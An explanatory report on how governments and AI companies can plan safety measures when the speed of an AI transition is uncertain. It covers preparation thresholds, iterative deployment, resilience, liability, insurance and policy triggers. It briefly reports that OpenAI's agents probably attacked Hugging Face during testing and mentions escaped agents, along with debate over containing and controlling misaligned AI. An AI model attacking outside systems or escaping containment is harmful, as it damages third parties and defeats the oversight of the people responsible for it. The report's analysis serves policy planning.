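Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that American AI legislation had largely stalled, but that the Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January and their leaders had called for a bill. Trump could veto it, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each house. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a federal law replaced state ones. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wants states to stay free to set stricter rules in most areas, and wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they followed the law.

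## What should safety planners do when the pace is uncertain?

Governments and companies have to choose most of their safety measures before they know how fast the transition will be. They can't train inspectors or build a new benefits system in the week after a breakthrough. But a measure that makes sense in a fast transition may waste money or do harm in a gradual one.

### Plans for different speeds

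People who expect a fast transition want the main protections ready beforehand, because there would be little time to correct mistakes. People who expect a gradual one would rather learn from each generation of AI and adjust the rules as they go. What is listed in the last column of the table supplements either plan, since the market can set a fast or slow pace.

| Area | If the transition is fast | If it is gradual | If the market sets the pace, add |
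|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Develop ways to supervise AI researchers before companies automate research | Study each model's failures and fix them in the next | Public money for safety work that no customer pays for |
| Security | Protect model weights and contain internal agents in advance | Strengthen defences as new attacks appear | Independent audits, and liability for damage by escaped agents |
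| Misuse | Restrict the most dangerous abilities and stockpile protective equipment | Help hospitals, schools and power companies defend themselves | Rewards for finding security holes, and disclosure of misuse |
| Employment | Prepare income support that can start within weeks | Retrain workers as jobs change | Taxes on AI companies to compensate people who lose work |
| Regulation | Write emergency powers in advance, with limits | Adapt the rules of each sector to experience | Insurance, disclosure and common standards for all frontier companies |

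The value of training people for new jobs can depend on how fast AI advances. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, by dkalish, describes a May 2025 debate between Sayash Kapoor and Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*. Kapoor expected many people to find work monitoring AI and checking its output. Lifland thought such jobs would not last long, because AI would soon be better than people at monitoring AI. A three-year course in supervising AI would be a good investment if Kapoor is right, but if Lifland is right, the jobs could be gone before the first students graduate.

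AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, wants to prevent a fast transition as well as prepare for one. In the scenario introduced in its *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a forecast. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as basically an arms control deal, under which neither country has to worry about the other cutting corners. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, say the extra decade is meant to allow time to solve alignment, share the benefits of AI and avoid concentrating power in a few hands.

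Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group thinks people can slow the development of superintelligence but can't stop it. Since the two governments might never agree to slow down, a planner who favours this deal still needs protections that would work without it.

### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

Iterative deployment means releasing successive systems early and learning from their use before building much stronger ones. In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that this was the best way to introduce AGI because people would experience the benefits and problems, and governments could write rules, while the stakes were still fairly low. OpenAI wanted to avoid giving the world only "one shot to get it right". It also thought that experts had been wrong about AI too often for anyone to plan well without such experience.

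*Planning for AGI and beyond* set out four possibilities, in which AGI arrives soon or late and the takeoff afterwards is slow or fast. Many people at OpenAI considered an early arrival with a slow takeoff the safest. They thought that if AGI came soon, coordination would be easier and fewer chips would have accumulated that could suddenly speed up progress.

The trouble with this argument is that a company can try to make AGI arrive sooner but can't ensure that the takeoff will be slow. If companies hurry and the software feedback loop turns out to be strong, AGI will arrive early and the takeoff will be fast, leaving less time to prepare. Hurrying also requires buying more chips, which can increase the overhang that an early arrival was supposed to avoid. Most of those chips may be used to serve customers, but a company could move many of them to research if it found that to be a better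 use.

OpenAI wrote that even a slow start would probably lead to rapid change in the final stages, and that AGI developers might have to coordinate to slow down at critical points. It also said it would significantly change its release plans if the dangers began to outweigh the benefits.

Iterative deployment has a more basic weakness, because the public learns nothing from systems used only inside a laboratory. Suppose a company uses each new model internally for three months before releasing it. If the model makes research four times faster, the company will do what used to be a year's research before the public sees the model. Most of the researchers in Field's interviews expected companies to keep more of their best research systems to themselves, which would widen the gap between what companies have and what the public has seen.

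OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when a limited number of staff used a model trained to work on long tasks, it failed in ways that the company's tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, improved the model's alignment, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and gave users more control before restoring limited access. The company concluded that the experience supported iterative deployment.

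This is good evidence that using a model on a small scale can reveal problems that tests don't. But outsiders learned only what OpenAI chose to publish, and only after the company had dealt with the problem. OpenAI found on 20 July, the day it published its account, that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, so using a model only internally doesn't guarantee that the damage stays inside the company.

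Planned Obsolescence favours much more openness about research, so that people can learn which developments are dangerous and stop them. But publishing everything could help competitors catch up, as Anthropic's McCandlish warned. A compromise would be to let independent inspectors see the research and publish their conclusions about safety without revealing the methods.

### The case for resilience

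Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to concentrate on resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb a shock and keep functioning. They don't think anyone can identify all of AI's risks before people use it. In Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay, they sort resilience measures into four groups:

- protecting things that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building the capacity to respond, for example by hiring technical experts in government and funding research on risks
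- setting up direct protections such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers
- spreading AI and the power to regulate it more widely, for example through open models and several competing regulators

They call the first three groups "no regret" policies because these would help whatever happens to AI. They admit that the fourth could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course.

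They worry that plans made for sudden superintelligence would concentrate power. Planners who see one uncontrollable system as the main danger might let only a few companies build advanced AI, under close government supervision. A flaw in one company's model could then affect almost everyone who uses AI, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines that ran Windows. Only those companies' employees would have the access needed for the most useful safety research. If someone stole or leaked a model, people who had relied on the restrictions might have few other defences. Narayanan also argues in his slides that limiting who can have AI makes the eventual shocks more sudden.

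Restrictions can also block useful technology. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan recall how the US government tried to limit encryption software because criminals might use it. It controlled exports and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

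These are good reasons to limit emergency powers, but a fast transition might still require some. In *Locked Down*, Leicht takes the security risks seriously but wants to divide authority over AI between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between the government and third parties. For instance, a law could let an agency halt a training run for 30 days but require a court or legislature to approve any extension. This would allow a quick response without giving one official lasting control over the industry.

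Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor more fundamentally. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects their practice of classing some risks as "speculative" and giving them low priority. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative because further research might show that the true risk is zero. They also expect organisations to test a system on less important work before trusting it with anything critical.

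That is a reasonable description of how a hospital might adopt AI, but a poor one of the agents that attacked Hugging Face during a test. Resilience also assumes that society can recover, so it is an incomplete answer to irreversible disasters. Its advantage is that a well-defended company is safer whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign government or an escaped AI.

Governments have invested little in resilience so far. Kapoor and Narayanan think this is partly because resilience needs new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can act alone to restrict a few companies. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience should be at the core of a competitive national AI strategy. That argument might appeal to politicians who care more about winning a race than about safety. But resilience relies on slow institutions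 doing many things well, so governments would have to start building it long before a fast transition.

### Making safety pay

When the market sets the pace, liability can reduce a careless company's advantage over a careful one. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company had failed to contain experimental systems. OpenAI disputes this, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. Around August, before the lawsuit, the company had already responded to the attack by moving a quarter of its production engineers to security work.

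Liability works best when the victim and the culprit are easy to identify, as they were in this case. It is much less useful against gradual disempowerment, where no single company causes the harm, or against a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

Insurance could make a company pay for risk before anything goes wrong. If there is a 2% chance each year of an accident that costs $5 billion, an insurer needs to charge at least $100 million a year. A company that halved the risk could save $50 million a year, but only if the insurer could tell that the risk had fallen. Insurers usually judge this from past claims, and there have been few large AI accidents. American nuclear operators must buy insurance and contribute to a shared pool if a serious accident at any reactor exceeds that reactor's insurance. A similar pool for AI would give each frontier company a financial reason to care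 about its rivals' safety.

Independent audits could supply some of the missing information. OpenAI has invited METR and Apollo Research, another AI testing organisation, to evaluate its models. But an auditor that a company can choose and dismiss has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could instead assign the auditors and fund them with a fee on all frontier companies.

Companies also know little about each other's safety work. Altman said in November that he didn't know whether Anthropic's approach was safe, and that Anthropic probably didn't know what OpenAI was doing. A company may then cut corners because it assumes its rivals are doing the same. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI wants shared standards so that laboratories don't fall behind for being cautious.

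Some safety research will still go unfunded because everyone benefits from it, including competitors. For example, a $100 million project might be worth $30 million to each of ten companies. No company would pay for it alone, although the ten together would gain $300 million. If the government charged each company $10 million and funded the project, each would be $20 million better off.

### How likely does a fast transition have to be?

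The decision to prepare depends on more than the probability of a fast transition. Let $W$ be the cost of preparing for speed when change turns out to be gradual, and $L$ the extra loss from being unprepared when it turns out to be fast. If the probability of a fast transition is $p$, preparation pays when

$$pL > (1-p)W$$

or, after rearranging, when

$$p > \frac{W}{W+L}$$

If being unprepared is ten times as bad as preparing unnecessarily, preparation is worthwhile when the chance of needing it is above about 9%. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

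The formula assumes that preparation prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only half, $L$ falls to 50 and the threshold rises.

| Cost of unnecessary preparation | Threshold if preparation prevents the whole loss | Half the loss | A fifth of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 17% | 33% |
| 50 | 33% | 50% | 71% |
| 100 | 50% | 67% | 83% |

Much of the dispute about preparing for a fast transition is therefore about costs. Suppose two people agree that the probability of a fast transition is 30%, but one thinks unnecessary preparation would cost 10 and the other thinks it would cost 100. If preparation prevents the whole loss from a fast transition, the first should prepare and the second shouldn't. But if unnecessary preparation costs only 10, two people who put the probability at 15% and 60% should both prepare.

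Sarma and colleagues explain why it is hard to agree on the costs. If a disaster strikes an unprepared country, everyone can see the harm and trace it to the failure to prepare. The harm from unnecessary regulation is spread out and slow to appear, and nobody can count the inventions that people never attempted. People may therefore underestimate $W$. But they could also justify almost any precaution by imagining a disaster large enough to raise $L$ as far as they like.

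Narayanan and Kapoor object to this kind of calculation altogether. They argue that nobody has a set of similar past events or a precise model from which to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, so the estimates are personal judgements that often differ by factors of ten or more. They also think that limiting access to AI could make disasters worse. If it does, $L$ is negative for such limits, and no probability of a fast transition would justify them.

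Their objection makes it unwise to rely on a single estimate, but the threshold can still be useful. If serious estimates range from 5% to 60%, a measure with a threshold of 2% is worth taking whichever estimate is right, while one with a threshold of 40% needs much better evidence.

Calculating a threshold for each measure separately also helps. To take invented figures, a system for reporting incidents might cost 1 if it proved unnecessary and prevent a loss of 20 in a fast transition, which gives a threshold of about 5%. Licensing every large model might cost 50 and prevent a loss of 60, which gives a threshold of about 45%. Someone who puts the probability of a fast transition at 25% should support the reporting system but not the licences. "Preparing for speed" is therefore too broad a policy to accept or reject as a whole.

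### When should plans change?

Sarma and colleagues recommend sorting policies by how much they depend on the date and speed of advanced AI. Technical expertise in government, the ability to test models, and forums for international cooperation would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict safety requirements in the near future make sense mainly if powerful AI is close, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense mainly if it isn't. Policymakers should openly state their assumptions about timing and decide in advance what evidence would make them reconsider.

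They suggest that planners revise their assumptions if, for example, AI can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research.

Weeks-long projects look some way off in real laboratory work, since OpenAI's agents still failed most four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful tasks of this length had needed at least one human intervention.

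It is harder to say how close AI is to automating half of AI research, because the answer depends on what people count. Several OpenAI teams no longer hold sessions to help researchers with technical problems, since agents now do much of that work. But researchers hand over very little high-level planning to them. AI could do more than half of the individual tasks while people still make nearly all the important decisions. A government that wants to use this trigger should define it before companies have a reason to dispute the result.

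A trigger can save money on expensive measures, provided that there is enough time to act on it. Take a measure that would cost 100 if change were gradual and prevent a loss of 100 if it were fast, and suppose the probability of a fast transition is 20%. Adopting it now has an expected cost of 80, and never adopting it has an expected cost of 20. Suppose a trigger would catch 70% of fast transitions in time but would also go off in 10% of gradual ones. The expected cost of waiting for it is

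$$0.2 \times 0.3 \times 100 + 0.8 \times 0.1 \times 100 = 14$$

so waiting for the trigger is the best choice. But if the government needed so long to respond that it caught only 30% of fast transitions in time, the cost would be 22, and it would do better to ignore the trigger. Cheap preparation, such as drafting the law and training the staff, is valuable partly because it shortens this delay.

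Sarma and colleagues warn against triggers that automatically set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten tests that were supposed to last for years, without any single milestone causing a dramatic change in policy. People disagree about what a milestone means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully predict. This is a strong objection to an automatic ban, but a weaker one to an automatic audit or a review within 30 days, which would do little harm after a false alarm.

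Triggers should also be able to relax a rule. If a government restricts a type of model because it expects attackers to use it, and several years of evidence show that defenders benefit more, it should lift the restriction. Otherwise a precaution against a fast transition could become permanent even if the transition turns out to be gradual.

### Where the two camps agree

In July 2025, a CSET workshop tried to find short-term predictions on which people with the fast and gradual views strongly disagreed, but failed. That November, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Thomas Larsen joined Narayanan and Kapoor to publish a list of views they all shared, in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

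They agreed that AI would remain a "normal technology" until someone built strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything a top human can, but faster and cheaper. They also agreed that the result would not be normal if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect that, because they think building strong AGI would require slow learning from the real world.

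The two groups expected AI to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, so high scores on those benchmarks would be a poor trigger for switching from one plan to the other. Their shared forecasts predate METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has probably doubled, and some may need revision. Their policy agreements depend much less on the forecasts:

- Alignment is an unsolved problem, and people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.
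- Current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.
- Frontier developers should disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should examine models during and after training.
- Governments need enough technical expertise to follow what the companies are doing.
- The spread of useful AI through the economy is generally good, partly because it helps people learn about AI and defend against it.
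- A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one.

The last point is especially important because it partly makes up for the main weakness of both iterative deployment and resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen, but they still want information about internal systems to reach the public quickly. They concede that their view is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Good evidence of a self-sustaining feedback loop would therefore give them reason to reconsider policies such as encouraging open models.

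Narayanan and Kapoor still disagree with Kokotajlo and his colleagues about what to do if AI becomes much more capable than people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that access limits, monitoring and other controls would help even if alignment remained imperfect. Kokotajlo and his colleagues think such controls would eventually fail against superhuman systems, so solving alignment would be essential. Since nobody knows which group is right, it makes sense to fund both kinds of research.

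Agreement among experts hasn't produced much binding policy. Kapoor and Narayanan noted in May 2026 that the federal government had taken no concrete action on transparency, audits or legal protection for safety researchers, although both camps supported all three. The external audits in the White House accord are voluntary.

### What works at any pace?

Some actions are worth taking whether the transition lasts two years or forty:

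- hiring government experts who can test frontier models before their release
- giving independent inspectors access to models that companies use internally
- requiring companies to report serious incidents, and protecting whistleblowers
- funding research on alignment and on controlling AI that may be misaligned
- keeping current AI out of sole control of critical systems
- improving the defences of hospitals, schools and power grids, and screening orders for synthetic DNA
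- building unemployment and retraining programmes that can expand quickly

None of these guarantees safety, and any of them could waste money if run badly. But their benefits don't depend on one forecast of the pace, whereas other actions can help at one pace and do harm at another.

| Action | When it works well | When it can backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing each new model early | Failures are small and people can correct them | A single failure could do permanent damage |
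| Releasing model weights openly | Defenders gain more than attackers | The model makes possible an attack that nobody can stop |
| Letting only a few companies build frontier AI | A serious danger is close and a short delay would help | Change takes decades and those companies entrench their power |
| Waiting for job losses before designing support | Losses build up over many years | Many jobs disappear within months |
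| Hurrying to build AGI to avoid an overhang | The takeoff is then slow | The feedback loop is strong |
| Writing detailed model tests into law | The tests remain useful for years | New models make them obsolete within months |

Sarma and colleagues point out that if the shortest forecasts are right, many useful preparations won't be ready in time, so governments should begin immediately and give priority to what they can do quickly. But they can't put off all the slow work. If a new unemployment system takes three years to build and mass job losses would come with only six months' warning, the government has to start building it two and a half years before the warning.
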